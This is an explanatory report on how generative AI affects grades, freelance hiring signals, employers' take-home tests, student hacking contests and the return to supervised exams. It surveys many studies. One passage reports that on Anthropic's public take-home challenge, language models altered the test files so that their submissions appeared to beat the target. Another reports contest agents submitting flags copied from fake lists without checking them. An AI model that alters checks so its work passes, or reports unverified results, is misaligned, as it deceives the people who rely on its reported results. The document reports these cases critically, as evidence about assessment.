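Students may have earned some of those As by learning more. In a field experiment by Gallegos, guidance on how to study with a course's AI assistant raised final-exam scores by 0.21 standard deviations. But CBS News' *Students who used AI were happier in class, UMass study finds* describes two economics classes with the same lectures and exams whose test scores did not differ measurably, even though one class encouraged AI and the other banned it.

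Chirikov tried to separate learning from inflation by comparing courses where homework counted for more or less of the grade. Students who have learned more should also do better in supervised exams, while students who hand in work done by AI gain only on what they do at home. He split the courses at the median homework weight, 30% of the grade, and estimated the effect of exposure in each half.

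In courses with little homework, full exposure raised the share of A grades by 1.7 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. In courses with more homework, the effect was 16 percentage points larger. This difference would be expected if AI was doing students' homework, and it is hard to explain by a general improvement in learning or by stronger students choosing exposed courses.

This evidence doesn't entirely rule out learning. The interval for the low-homework courses runs from about −7 to 11 points, so a moderate gain is possible. Also, students who learned to write better would show it mainly in essays, and they write most essays at home. Splitting average grades the same way gives a difference in the same direction, but it is not statistically significant.

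Chirikov also ran a placebo test, which looks for an effect where there should be none. He replaced writing and coding with oral presentations, which AI can't give for a student, and found no significant rise in grades. But the estimate for A grades was 6 points with a standard error of 9, so the confidence interval easily includes the 13 points he found for writing and coding. The test is too imprecise to add much support to his main result.

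### Two more universities

In *Generative AI's Impact on Student Achievement and Implications for Worker Productivity* (2026, first published in 2025), Hausman, Rigbi and Weisburd studied about 37,000 students at a leading Israeli university. They called a course AI-compatible if at least 40% of the grade came from home assignments, home exams and presentations, and AI-incompatible if at most 10% did. Most students take both kinds of course, so the researchers could compare the same student across the two.

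AI-compatible grades rose by 0.97 points out of 100 relative to AI-incompatible ones in the academic year of ChatGPT's release, and by 1.48 points the year after. These averages include students who did not use AI. Dividing the first-year figure by the share of students who did gives an estimated gain of 3.5 points per user. The gains were largest among low grades, and the chance of failing fell by about 30%. In Texas, by contrast, the change was among the top grades.

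The Israeli result weakens under stricter comparisons. When Hausman and colleagues matched each AI-compatible course with a similar incompatible one, the second-year gain shrank to between 0.5 and 0.75 points and was no longer statistically significant. The gain disappeared when they held each course's degree of AI-compatibility fixed over time. In the main analysis, a course that replaces its exam with an essay changes groups, and the switch to an essay may itself affect grades.

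Zumel Dumlao, Wang and colleagues are more sceptical in *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (2026). They collected records of 138,386 students at a public university in the American Midwest from 2016 to 2025. They measured exposure by the share of the final grade that came from unsupervised work in 2019, before the pandemic or ChatGPT could have changed it.

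Their main difficulty was the pandemic. Between 2020 and 2022, grades in courses with more unsupervised work fell relative to other courses, and nobody knows how much of that shift would have lasted without ChatGPT. If b is the change since 2019, c is the change during the pandemic, and k is the share of c that lasted, the effect of AI is

b − kc.

The researchers estimate b at 0.010 grade points and c at −0.060. If the pandemic's effects had vanished by 2023, k is 0 and AI raised grades by 0.01 points, which is not detectable. If those effects lasted in full, k is 1 and AI raised grades by 0.07 points. The table uses the conversions of Zumel Dumlao and colleagues to put the three studies on a common scale, with 95% intervals in brackets.

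| Comparison | Average grade (0 to 4) | Share of A grades |
|---|---|---|
| Chirikov: no exposure to full exposure | +0.12 (0.02 to 0.22) | +13 points (7 to 19) |
| Zumel Dumlao and colleagues: same, if pandemic effects vanished | +0.01 (−0.08 to 0.10) | +11 points (2 to 20) |
| Zumel Dumlao and colleagues: same, if pandemic effects lasted | +0.07 (0.03 to 0.12) | +3 points (−1 to 7) |
| Hausman and colleagues: high against low exposure, first year | +0.04 or +0.10, depending on the conversion | |

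The studies disagree less about average grades than their conclusions suggest. Neither of the Midwestern estimates differs significantly from Chirikov's, and Zumel Dumlao and colleagues can't exclude a rise of up to 0.11 points in a fully unsupervised course, which they emphasise is less than half the step from B to B-plus. They also found no detectable change in failure rates and no sign that weaker students gained more than stronger ones.

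If the pandemic's effects lasted, the two studies conflict on A grades. Chirikov still finds a rise of 11 points when he uses only 2021 and 2022 as his baseline, while the comparable figure in the Midwestern study is 3. Differences in how the studies measure exposure to AI may explain some of this gap. Chirikov's measure mostly captures essays, which AI could already write well in 2023. The Midwestern measure counts all unsupervised work, including math problem sets that early models often got wrong.

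### Why average grades are a poor test

Grades can become much less informative about skill while rising only slightly, as in the model of outsourcing described earlier. Grades near the ceiling also have little room to rise. The average at the Midwestern university is about 3.5, between a B-plus and an A-minus. Where teachers grade to a fixed distribution, AI can change who gets the As without changing how many there are. Hausman and colleagues found no significant rise in grades in courses with standardised grading.

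A better test is whether grades still rank students the way other evidence does. Zumel Dumlao and colleagues measured how well scores on the SAT and ACT, which students take under supervision before college, predicted grades within each course. Before the pandemic, students with 100 more SAT points earned grades 0.21 points higher on average. After ChatGPT's release, this gap did not shrink detectably more in courses with more unsupervised work than in other courses. The results rule out an extra drop of more than 0.035 points, about a sixth of the original gap.

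This is the best evidence against a general collapse in what grades show, but it is consistent with substantial damage. In the simple model, if a tenth of students outsource at random, the slope falls by only a tenth, which the Midwestern data can't exclude. The correlation falls by a fifth because outsourced work also adds noise unrelated to skill. The loss would be smaller at a university where honest grades are already nearly as high as the grades AI's work receives. The measured slope also fell in courses of all kinds, for reasons the researchers could not identify. Many recent applicants did not submit test scores.

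Hausman and colleagues report the opposite at the Israeli university, where students' rankings became less consistent after ChatGPT came out. So grades in these courses probably still carried real information about students in 2025, but less than before in at least some places.

### Word problems and graph problems

Course grades mix exams, homework and teachers' judgement, so a change in grades can't easily show whether students' skills have changed. Skills are easier to track on the ALEKS mathematics platform, which records individual answers and where some users take tests under supervision. Rismanchian and colleagues first examined 3.2 million records of students learning on the platform between 2015 and 2025. They compared how long students spent on word problems and on graph problems, which are harder to give to a chatbot because students answer them by moving points and lines on the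 screen.

Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, college students' time on word problems fell by 26.9% relative to graph problems. The fall was 31.3% in high school and 9.0% in middle school, with no detectable change in grade 5. Older students work more on their own and have freer access to chatbots, so we would expect this pattern if AI were the cause.

The researchers tested whether students had simply become quicker at word problems, using 12.2 million response times from the ALEKS placement test, which more than 400 American colleges use to assign new students to mathematics courses. Response times on word problems fell by 11.6% relative to graph problems when students were unsupervised, but did not change when they were supervised. If students had become quicker, their times would have fallen under supervision too.

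The researchers then looked at right and wrong answers, using only the roughly one in thirty questions that the placement test assigns at random. The test normally chooses each question according to how the student has done so far, which would distort a comparison over time. As described in the first section, the odds of a correct answer on word problems, relative to graph problems, fell by 25% under supervision and rose by 85% without it. If students had started out getting 60% of the word problems right, and nothing else had changed, that figure would have fallen to about 53% with supervision and risen to about 74% without it.

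Scores on the unsupervised test rose while supervised scores fell, so the unsupervised test has become a worse measure of skill. Students also seem to have become less able to solve word problems, since their scores fell on the supervised test, where they had no AI to help them. A college that saw only the unsupervised scores would wrongly conclude that its new students were getting better at word problems.

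The evidence for the first problem is stronger. Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI use could push the two sets of scores in opposite directions. But AI would raise unsupervised scores whatever was happening to students' skills, so the fall in supervised scores could have another cause. For example, students who missed months of school in the pandemic may read less well, which would hurt them more on word problems than on graphs. The data on these random questions start only in mid-2020, so there is no earlier baseline to check this against. The supervised sample also has only 6,698 answers, so the size of the fall is very uncertain.

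The researchers also could not see who used AI, and they measured study time in different students from those who took the placement test. Four of the five authors work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS. Still, AI is a plausible cause of the fall, since the Turkish experiment showed that practising with a chatbot can lower students' scores when they later work without one.

### Do graph problems really resist AI?

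The comparison assumes that students could not easily use AI on graph problems. This was nearly true in 2023 but is less true now. A student can photograph a graph and ask a model to read it, or ask which points to plot and then place them by hand. Rismanchian and colleagues call the boundary "a moving target", since some AI systems can now operate a browser.

The assumption seems to have held reasonably well, because the time students spent on graph problems stayed stable until the data ended in 2025. If they had been giving many of these problems to AI, that time should have fallen too.

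The estimates would also be too small if the assumption partly failed. If students used AI on some graph problems, the gap in study time between the two types would understate how much they used it overall. If their graph skills also declined, the fall in word-problem skills relative to graph skills would understate the total decline. This problem is greater for future studies, because once AI can do both types of problem equally well, the gap in study time could close and students would appear to have gone back to doing their own work.

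### Homework and exams in the same class

Homework is meant to be practice for the exam, so homework marks should predict exam marks. *Synthetic Fluency and Epistemic Offloading in Undergraduate Mathematics* (Wang, Xia and Ye, 2025) tested this in eleven classes at Wenzhou-Kean University in China, all of which had unsupervised homework and a supervised midterm and final. The correlations in the table compare students' rank orders on a scale from −1 to 1.

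| Course | Classes | Average homework score | Average final score | Homework and final | Midterm and final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business Calculus | 2 | 97 to 99 | 73 to 76 | 0.41 and 0.55 | 0.60 and 0.50 |
| Linear Algebra | 7 | 91 to 100 | 49 to 79 | −0.18 to 0.52 | 0.26 to 0.72 |
| Calculus III | 2 | 97 to 99 | 53 to 57 | 0.27 and 0.39 | 0.69 and 0.54 |

In nine of the eleven classes, the midterm predicted the final better than homework did. Homework predicted the final least well in the more conceptual courses. Wang and colleagues suggest that students in those courses give whole problems to AI because they can't solve them alone, whereas students in Business Calculus use it mainly to save time.

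Requiring handwritten homework made little difference here, though many teachers hope it will discourage AI use. The two Business Calculus classes did the same problems, one online and the other as written solutions, and their homework and final averages were within about two points of each other. In Linear Algebra, the correlations between homework and final exam scores were 0.46 and −0.18 in the classes with handwritten homework, and 0.37 and 0.52 in the online classes of the same semester. This isn't surprising, because students can copy a chatbot's solution by hand.

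The classes are too small to support the stronger claims. Wang and colleagues call the correlation of −0.18 a "smoking gun", but in a class of 25 to 30 students its 95% interval runs from roughly −0.5 to 0.2. The differences between courses could also be chance. In one Linear Algebra class, homework scores averaged 99.7 with a standard deviation of 0.8, so there was almost no variation to correlate with exam scores. The Linear Algebra final also changed from mostly computation in the spring to mostly concepts in the autumn, which probably explains much of the drop in exam scores.

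The study's most serious gap is that it has no data from before ChatGPT. Students copied homework from friends and solution manuals long before 2022, so these correlations might have been just as low then. The study does show that homework marks in these classes were a very weak indicator of who could do the mathematics, whatever the reason.

### Subjects, countries and employers

None of the grade studies provides much evidence on how the damage varies by subject. Hausman and colleagues attribute their result to courses outside science, engineering and business. But their estimates for science and engineering are about as large as those for other subjects, only less precise, so there may well be an effect there too. Evidence on computing is especially limited. Chirikov had too few coding courses to measure the effect in them, and the syllabus archive at the Midwestern university excludes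 the computer science, business and nursing programmes.

The three studies also cover only three research universities in two countries. Grades may have lost less of their value as evidence of skill at universities with a stronger tradition of final exams, and more at those that teach mostly online. The results may already be out of date, because the Israeli data end in 2024 and the American data in 2025, and the average suspicion score in the Purdue programming course nearly tripled between 2025 and 2026.

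It is also unclear whether employers have begun to discount grades. Hausman and colleagues argue that compressed grades will lead firms to screen applicants in other ways, and they are linking their student records to tax data on graduates' earnings. If employers have lost confidence in grades, a high average should raise recent graduates' pay by less than it did for those who graduated before ChatGPT. However, employers would struggle to discount grades accurately because a transcript doesn't usually show which marks came from supervised exams.

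## What has happened to job applications, hiring tests and open competitions?

Employers who want more than a transcript usually read an application, set a test, or look for people who have done well in open competitions. Applicants and competitors mostly do this work unobserved, so AI can affect it just as it can affect homework.

### Why a good cover letter used to mean something

Employers can't check most of what a cover letter says, but they can learn something from the trouble an applicant took to write it. This is the idea behind the signalling models mentioned earlier, in which a credential is informative because less able people find it harder to earn. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) counts time and tedium, as well as money, among the costs of a signal. Its example is about education, but the numbers, multiplied by 100, work just as well for letters.

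Suppose an able freelancer's work is worth $200 to a client and a less able one's is worth $100. The client can't tell them apart, so she pays $200 to anyone whose letter shows a good grasp of the job and $100 to everyone else. Writing such a letter takes $75 worth of the able freelancer's time. It takes $150 worth of the less able freelancer's time, because he finds the job harder to understand. With AI, either of them can write one for about a dollar.

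| Freelancer | Cost of a good letter without AI | Net gain from writing it | Cost with AI | Net gain from writing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Able | $75 | $25 | $1 | $99 |
| Less able | $150 | −$50 | $1 | $99 |

Without AI, only able freelancers write good letters, so the client is right to pay more to those who do. Once AI lets every freelancer write a good letter, she pays $200 for work worth $150 on average, if half of them are able. She will eventually notice, ignore the letters and offer everyone $150.

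A letter can separate able freelancers from less able ones only if the extra pay ($100 here) is more than the letter costs the able and less than it costs the less able. This can still be true when letters become cheaper. If AI had cut the two costs to $7.50 and $15, the client could in principle have asked for ten times as much tailoring, and only the able would have supplied it. But a letter can be tailored only so closely, and AI can do the extra tailoring for both freelancers at the same price. Once their costs are equal, no amount of extra pay can be more than one freelancer's cost and less than the other's.

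Spence also pointed out that signalling can be wasteful. The able freelancer keeps only $125 after paying for the letter, so both freelancers would be better off if nobody wrote letters and the client paid everyone $150. Both gain because the client in the example hires everyone. When she can hire only one of sixty applicants, the letters also affect who does the work.

### Letters on a freelancing platform

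In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied whether letters worked this way on Freelancer.com, where clients post small jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a short written proposal. Their data cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. ChatGPT came out near the middle of this period, and in April 2023 the platform gave paying members a tool that writes a proposal with one click. Clients can't see who used it.

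The researchers had a language model score each proposal from 0 to 18, mainly on how closely it engaged with the particular job. Proposals that a freelancer had copied almost word for word from an earlier application got no points for tailoring. The researchers estimated from the platform's click records how long each freelancer had spent reading the job post and writing the proposal. Before ChatGPT, the average was only a minute and a half, but the same freelancer scored higher on proposals that took longer.

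| Observed on the platform | Before ChatGPT | From late March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average proposal score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Price cut that raised the chance of being hired as much as a one-standard-deviation better proposal | $26 | $15 |
| Extra chance of finishing the job with five stars, per three points of proposal score | 4.7 percentage points | 0.8 percentage points |

The last row covers only hired freelancers and compares people with similar prices, reputations and countries of residence. The later sample has just 1,659 of them, but that is enough to show a real decline, because the 95% interval for the later figure runs from about −0.8 to 2.3 points, well below the earlier estimate.

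Freelancers who spent longer on an application were still more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating, but clients could no longer tell from the proposal how much effort had gone into it. Proposals from the platform's AI tool averaged 11.9 points, and those that took longer scored lower.

These are before-and-after comparisons, and other things changed too. The average number of applications per job rose from 29 to 63, and clients may have started giving some of the easier coding to AI. But the timing suggests that AI writing was the main cause, because the link between proposal scores and hiring began to weaken soon after ChatGPT's release and weakened further when the platform introduced its own tool.

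Cui, Dias and Ye had a better comparison in *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025), because only some of the platform's users had access to the tool at first. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *AI is killing the cover letter*, they analysed over 5 million letters, and freelancers with access won more interviews. The weakest writers improved most. Across the platform, the correlation between a tailored letter and a reply from the client fell by 51%, and past reviews became a better predictor of who was hired. Reputation also came to matter more in Galdin and Silbert's data, where a one-standard-deviation better reputation was worth as much as a $28 price cut before ChatGPT and a $46 cut afterwards.

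*Labor market signals* (2026) reports two field experiments in which AI improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but didn't bring more interview invitations. The improvements were mostly in standard passages that recruiters cared less about. The applicants had only ChatGPT 3.5 (SUFE's *AI improves cover letters, but worsens matching in the labor market*), but current models can tailor the whole letter.

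### What the hiring model adds

Galdin and Silbert's most widely quoted results come from a simulation. They fitted a model of the platform to data from before ChatGPT, then removed written proposals, so that clients could judge freelancers only by price, reputation and other visible facts. In the simulated market, clients hired the most able fifth of freelancers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Average wages fell 5% because able freelancers tended to have higher costs and could not easily compete on price. Clients lost almost nothing overall because they paid less for the weaker work.

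Nobody observed these changes in hiring, but LeadDev, a trade publication, reported the 5% fall in wages as though it had already happened. The average winning bid on the platform did fall by about 5%, from $113 to $108. However, the average of all bids fell by nearly as much, and having twice as many applicants per job could have lowered prices even if no information had been lost.

The simulation probably overstates what had happened by 2024, because real clients still gave proposals some weight. It also measures ability indirectly, inferring it from the price and effort each freelancer chose, on the assumption that able people need less effort to write good proposals. The data on completed jobs support this assumption, but "the most able fifth" doesn't mean the top fifth on any test. The direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

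### Anthropic's take-home test

Employers who learn little from letters can ask applicants to do some of the work. Tristan Hume, an engineer at the AI company Anthropic, designed such a test and described what happened to it in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* (January 2026). Applicants had four hours at home to speed up a program running on a simulated computer chip. The task was close to the real job, and candidates could use AI, as they would at work. From early 2024, more than 1,000 people took the test, and it helped Anthropic hire most of its performance engineering team.

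By May 2025, more than half of the candidates would have scored higher by giving the whole task to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's own models. Its successor, Claude Opus 4, then beat almost everyone's four-hour result. Hume found where Opus 4 began to struggle and started a second, two-hour version of the test from that point. That version worked for several months. Claude Opus 4.5 passed it in under an hour, and after two hours had matched the best human score, which came from someone who had used an earlier Claude model heavily.

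Hume decided against banning AI, partly because a ban would be hard to enforce and partly because engineers use AI on the job. He also considered requiring candidates to do much better than Claude alone. But people typically spend half of the two-hour test understanding the problem, so they would have been trying to catch up with Claude, and their best strategy might have been to watch it work.

So he looked for a task that Claude could not do. He first tried a difficult problem from his own work, about rearranging data in a chip's memory. Opus 4.5 solved it when he let it think for longer, probably because many engineers had written about similar problems. He then wrote puzzles, inspired by a series of programming games, that use a tiny, strange set of instructions. Opus 4.5 failed the one he tested it on, and his colleagues could still outperform it.

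The puzzles resemble nothing an engineer would do on the job, whereas the original test showed candidates what the work was like. Hume regrets this but thinks "realism may be a luxury we no longer have." The parts of the job that people still do better than AI, such as tough debugging and designing whole systems, are hard to test objectively in two hours.

This is a problem for the proposal to test people with their tools. The original test measured how well candidates did with Claude's help, and it stopped working when Claude alone could match the best of them. An employer can avoid this by choosing tasks that AI does badly, but the job may include fewer of those every year.

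Anthropic published the retired test as an open challenge and invited anyone who got the program below 1,487 clock cycles, Opus 4.5's best result at launch, to send in a CV. On the first day, every entry below 1,300 cycles was invalid. In each case a language model had altered the test files to make the problem easier, according to the notes Anthropic (2026) published with the code. Newer models have since beaten the target legitimately. Paradigm's *About the Anthropic Take-Home Challenge*, which describes an unofficial leaderboard, lists a single four-hour run in which Claude Fable 5 reached 999 cycles. An entry of 1,400 cycles would have impressed Anthropic in January, but now it may show only that the applicant used a newer model. Newer models may also be able to solve the replacement puzzles, since Hume chose them by checking that Opus 4.5 failed.

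Other employers have had the same trouble. Elicit's *Engineering interviews in the era of agents* describes a new take-home task that Opus 4.5 solved almost on its first attempt.

### A student hacking contest

In a capture-the-flag contest, competitors break into deliberately insecure programs to find hidden strings of text, called flags, which they submit for points. People have long taken a high rank as evidence of skill in computer security. Carnegie Mellon University's CyLab runs picoCTF, one of the largest such contests for students, which had 14,286 participants in 2026. *Skill or Shortcut?* (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, 2026) compared that year's results with those of the previous five years.

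| | 2021 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard challenges solved by teams ranked 6th to 50th | 71% | 88% | 81% | 100% |
| Points between 1st and 50th place | 5,150 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 0 |
| Teams in the top group that finished within 24 hours | 0% | 6% | 0% | 18% |

In 2026 the top fifty teams solved every challenge, so the organisers could rank them only by speed. The first correct answer to a typical hard challenge came 5 minutes after the contest opened, down from 40 minutes or more in earlier years. That figure depends only on the fastest team for each challenge, so a few teams with good AI agents could have produced it. The results for ordinary competitors are better evidence of a general change. The share of the field that solved a typical hard challenge rose from 5–7% to more than 18%, and half of American school teams solved at least one, up from about a fifth the year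 before.

Some competitors let AI agents work without supervision. CyLab logged automated scanning and wrong flags submitted faster than anyone could type them. Several people wrote to the organisers to contest disqualifications or complain about their agents, which had copied flags from fake lists online and submitted them without checking. Some asked CyLab to get the lists taken down. This evidence is preliminary and comes from a small share of competitors, but it resembles the first day of Anthropic's challenge, when people also submitted AI work they had evidently not checked.

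CyLab could not see who used AI, so Kearns and colleagues argue by ruling out other explanations. They say the challenges were no easier than before, although this is the organisers' own judgement. Leaked answers usually spread late and among weaker teams, whereas in 2026 the fast solutions came immediately and from the top teams. Their argument that the field had not become more talented is less convincing. They say newcomers did much better while returning competitors improved less often. Of those who came back in 2022, 84% had raised their percentile rank, compared with only 41% of those who came back after 2023. But a percentile rank compares people with the rest of the field, so a stronger group of newcomers would make it harder for returning competitors to raise their rank, even if everyone's skills were growing. For the same reason, the fall from 84% to 41% is poor evidence that AI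 made anyone less skilled.

AI is still by far the most likely cause, because it is hard to believe that newcomers, schoolchildren and top teams all became so much more talented in a single year, and AI systems could already do this work. In April 2025, Hack The Box, a security training company, ran a contest in which AI teams competed openly against 403 human teams. Five of the eight AI teams solved 19 of the 20 challenges, according to Kearns and colleagues. The picoCTF results can't show how many competitors used AI or how much of the work it did.

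Some contest platforms now let event hosts decide whether to allow AI. Paradigm's leaderboard lists its AI runs as "non-competing rows" so that people can compare themselves with the models, but it can't show whether a human entrant had AI help. CyLab is keeping its worldwide scoreboard but giving it less weight as evidence of learning. It is also developing challenges that require an explanation as well as a flag, and classroom contests where competitors can see each other work.

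### How employers have changed their interviews

Anthropic's own rules show that employers have not settled how much AI applicants may use. In early 2025 its application form asked candidates not to use AI assistants (reproduced in Willison, 2025). By July, Anthropic's *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* (2025) told them to write a first draft themselves and then use Claude to refine it. Candidates still had to do take-home tests and live interviews without AI unless the company said otherwise. Anthropic allowed AI on Hume's test, so whether an applicant could use it might change from one stage to the next.

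By September 2025, large software companies were asking candidates harder questions, while start-ups were dropping take-home tests and algorithm puzzles (Orosz 2025, *The Pulse #146*). Elicit, which makes AI tools for researchers, now values the ability to review AI-written code and finds that candidates who lack it stand out. An interviewer can assess this ability by letting candidates use AI and watching what they accept, question and correct.

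Candidates can still use AI in a live interview if it is held over video. Elicit has met some who used AI to answer screening questions in real time, and others who used it to alter their appearance on camera. This is the main argument for interviewing in person, where the employer can see who is answering and what tools they are using.

Employers also need to know whether an interview predicts how well someone will do the job. Hume's evidence for the original test, which allowed AI, is encouraging but anecdotal. One early candidate scored far above everyone else and, soon after joining, found a way around a bug that was blocking a launch. Scores on the new puzzles match the quality of candidates' past work, but this doesn't show that they predict later performance at Anthropic. An employer rarely learns how the people it rejected would have done. If it hires only high scorers, their scores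 will differ little, and even a good test will seem to predict performance poorly.

The programming experiment described earlier gives some indirect support for interviews without AI, because students who knew more computer science built better applications with AI. But the link was modest, and building a small application for a study is much simpler than doing a job. To compare interviews with and without AI properly, an employer could give the same candidates both, hire without looking at one of the scores, and see which score better predicted how well they were working a year later.

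A record of finished work seems to have kept more of its value. On Freelancer.com, a freelancer's reputation predicted five-star job completion nearly as well after ChatGPT's release as before. Galdin suggests letting a new hire do the first tenth of a job before offering the rest (Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*). Both approaches judge people by how well they work when they can use AI, which suits employers who care only about the result.

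Relying on past work is hardest on people who don't have any yet. After ChatGPT's release, a fifth of applications in Galdin and Silbert's data came from freelancers whom no client had ever hired, up from an eighth. Several of Anthropic's best performance engineers came straight from university, and Hume says the company hired them with confidence because they did well on the take-home test.

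## What does supervised in-person testing secure, and what does it miss?

People with no past work to show can still take a supervised test. Universities, exam boards and professional bodies are returning to this method. In the ALEKS results, supervised and unsupervised scores moved in opposite directions, which suggests that supervision makes a real difference. But a supervised test can only show that a particular person answered particular questions under particular conditions. Much of the current argument is about whether those answers reveal the skills that matter.

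### What a supervisor has to establish

A supervisor needs to know who is taking the test, what help they can get, and whether they saw the questions beforehand. Getting any of these wrong can make the score worthless. Each test format has its own weak points.

| Format | Who is taking the test? | What help can they reach? | Did they see the questions early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam hall | Teachers may recognise the candidates; otherwise staff check identity documents | Staff see the whole room and keep phones out, but may miss small devices | Everyone starts at once, so a leak has to come before the exam |
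| Test centre | Strangers check identity documents | Candidates use the centre's computers in a room built for testing | Candidates sit on different days, so early ones can pass questions on |
| Remote supervision | Staff or software compare a face on camera with a document | The camera shows part of a private room, and the software sees one computer | Questions appear on many private screens |
| Oral exam in person | The examiner talks to the candidate, and often knows them | Quick follow-up questions leave little time to consult anything | Candidates can pass on the opening questions but not the follow-ups |

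Exam halls are less secure than they were. Sir Ian Bauckham, the head of Ofqual, England's regulator of school exams, told exam boards in the *Letter to awarding organisations about artificial intelligence in non-exam assessments* (2026) that he was increasingly concerned about wearable technology. Some glasses that look much like ordinary ones now contain a camera and an AI assistant. Bauckham expects boards to have trained invigilators by summer 2027 to spot such devices, but he added that boards cannot rely on invigilators alone.

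Supervising an exam does not stop its questions from leaking beforehand. A candidate who memorised leaked answers looks the same to an invigilator as one who knows the subject, so examiners have to write new questions often and check the results for odd patterns.

Remote supervision has the most gaps because the candidate controls the room and usually the computer. It also faces legal limits in Europe. The EU's AI Act treats software that monitors students during tests as high-risk, and since February 2025 it has banned emotion recognition in education (Constantin, 2026, *MIT report says AI can complete almost any undergraduate assignment it sets*). Companies therefore can't sell European universities a system that claims to detect cheating from a student looking nervous.

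### Princeton's exams

Students can take an exam in person without being supervised. Scheduled take-home finals at Princeton fell from 168 in spring 2025 to 49 in spring 2026, according to student newspaper figures quoted in the UCLA Faculty Association's *Straws in the Wind* (2026). The economics department now gives only in-person finals.

These figures overstate the return to supervision. Over the same year, the number of papers, projects and presentations rose by 61, about half as much as the number of take-home exams fell. Teachers watch presentations, but students write papers unobserved, so some courses may have replaced one vulnerable assessment with another.

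No one supervised Princeton's in-person exams that spring either. Under the Honor Code, which dates from 1893, students pledged not to cheat and had to report classmates who did. The system relied on students' willingness to report each other, but when The Daily Princetonian (2026) surveyed that year's seniors, 46.8% said they had known of a violation and chosen not to report it, while fewer than 1% said they had reported anyone.

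On 11 May 2026, Princeton's faculty voted, with one member against, to supervise all in-class exams from July. According to Bonette (2026), in *After 133 Years, Princeton Is Going Back to Proctoring Exams*, the dean proposed the change because AI had made cheating easier and phones and other devices were now so small that classmates could hardly notice them. WHYY's *Princeton ends century-old tradition of unsupervised exams amid AI concerns* adds that students feared having their personal details published online (doxing) if they reported a classmate. Of 806 students, 50.1% favoured supervision and 44.9% opposed it.

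First-year students in Stanford's compulsory civics and liberal arts courses will take reading quizzes in class and hand in essays on paper, after students suggested ways to be judged on their own knowledge (The College Fix's *Stanford students demand in-class quizzes to combat AI cheating* (2026)). The quizzes are supervised, but the essays are supervised only if students also write them in class.

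### Professional bodies return to test centres

The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA), a British-based body that examines accountants in many countries, introduced remote exams during the pandemic. It ended them in March 2026, except for candidates with medical needs or no exam centre available (Kingsley Napley, *Accountancy regulators confront AI cheating in exams*, 2026). Its chief executive, Helen Brand, said the reason was that cheating systems were outpacing the safeguards, and that AI tools had brought the problem to a tipping point (City AM, *Accountancy body reverts to in-person exams over AI cheating fears*). She accepts that people also cheat in person, according to Starling Insights, so the claim is only that test centres are easier to police.

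The change has been hard on candidates in remote places. PQ Magazine's *Remote exams U-turn* reports complaints that Northern Ireland had one centre and that Devon and Cornwall had none, and one student faced a 280-mile round trip. Some students planned to watch whether pass rates fell in March, but a fall would be hard to interpret because some candidates may have stopped entering and others would be tired from travelling. Because ACCA candidates take a series of exams, a better check would compare how people who passed remotely and people who passed at a centre do on their next exam at a centre. If remote passes were as trustworthy, the two groups should do about equally well, once researchers allow for differences in their earlier marks.

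The LSAT, the admission test for most American law schools, also moved to in-person testing in August 2026, with exceptions only for people who live far from a test centre and for some medical or disability-related needs (Krinsky, *Registration Is Open for the 2026-2027 LSAT Testing Cycle*, 2026). The stated reason was the test's long-term security and integrity (TaxProf Blog, *LSAC Ends Remote Testing Option*, 2026), and AI was not the main issue. ABA Journal's *LSAT moves to in-person testing in August after China cheating scandal* links the decision to organised cheating, and FindLaw describes services that reportedly bypassed the security software so that stand-ins could take the test. FindLaw also notes that test centres may need stronger identity checks, since a stand-in can turn up in person too.

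In August 2025, 39% of the 26,559 people who took the LSAT did so remotely. *Is Remote Testing Ending?*, on the commercial admissions site GradPilot, reports that, according to the test's owner, remote candidates were about 40% of the total but had most of the scores on hold for integrity checks. If that is right, a remote score was at least one and a half times as likely to be on hold as a score from a test centre. This is weak evidence of more cheating by remote candidates, because remote monitoring may record more behaviour that looks suspicious.

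### What England's regulator wants

The broadest official push for supervision is in England. The Office for Students, which regulates English universities, and Advance HE, a charity that supports university teaching, published a joint study on 11 November 2026. For it, they spoke to more than 300 people from at least 127 institutions, including 91 students or student representatives (McVitty (2026), in *OfS and Advance HE assess the state of the sector*).

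The Office for Students' *Making AI work for students* (2026) concludes that students can frequently use AI to complete unsupervised assessments to a high standard without having the skills being tested. Detection tools don't reliably find this AI use, and universities usually can't establish whether a student has kept to their rules. The report therefore recommends "secure" assessments, designed to prevent AI use, as often the most effective kind. These include closed-book exams, presentations, practical tests and performances. The report also supports assignments that allow AI, provided they still test what the course is meant to teach.

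Interviews like these are good evidence that the problem exists across many universities, but they can't show how much of a typical degree it affects. Survey figures can also mislead. The House of Lords Library's *Is AI weakening the value of a university degree?* (2026) cites a survey in which 94% of British students had used AI to help with assessed work, but only 12% said they had used AI-generated text directly. The 12% figure is probably too low, since students had to admit to something many universities punish. It also leaves out any students who rewrote an AI system's whole argument in their own words.

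Josh Fleming, the regulator's director of strategy, called for "far greater use of AI-free assessment". If universities fail to meet its requirements, the regulator can attach conditions to their registration, fine them, or suspend their access to grants and student support funding, according to EconoTimes' *England Regulator Urges Universities to Make AI-Era Grades Reliable* (2026). But Fleming and Harrison-Graves (2026) write in *Making AI work for students* that institutions are best placed to decide what works, and that heavy-handed intervention could hold back innovation. McVitty, who edits the higher education site Wonkhe, finds the conclusions fairly obvious and would have preferred more on how to carry them out, since many universities have little money to do so.

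In August 2026 the think tank Policy Exchange argued that unsupervised online exams already fail England's regulatory requirements (MLex's *UK universities need stronger exam regulation to keep pace with AI* (2026)) and called for an immediate ban. *Universities and AI* (telescoper, 2026), by an academic at Maynooth University in Ireland, proposes that no unsupervised coursework should count towards passing a year or towards the final degree. The e-Assessment Association, an industry group, replies in *AI has exposed weaknesses in university assessment* that universities should make remote tests more secure instead of abandoning them. The association has an interest in digital testing, but it is right that the location itself doesn't matter. If a remote exam verified identity and prevented outside help and leaks as well as a test centre does, there would be no reason to prefer the centre.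 After years of experience with remote exams, ACCA decided that it couldn't achieve this.

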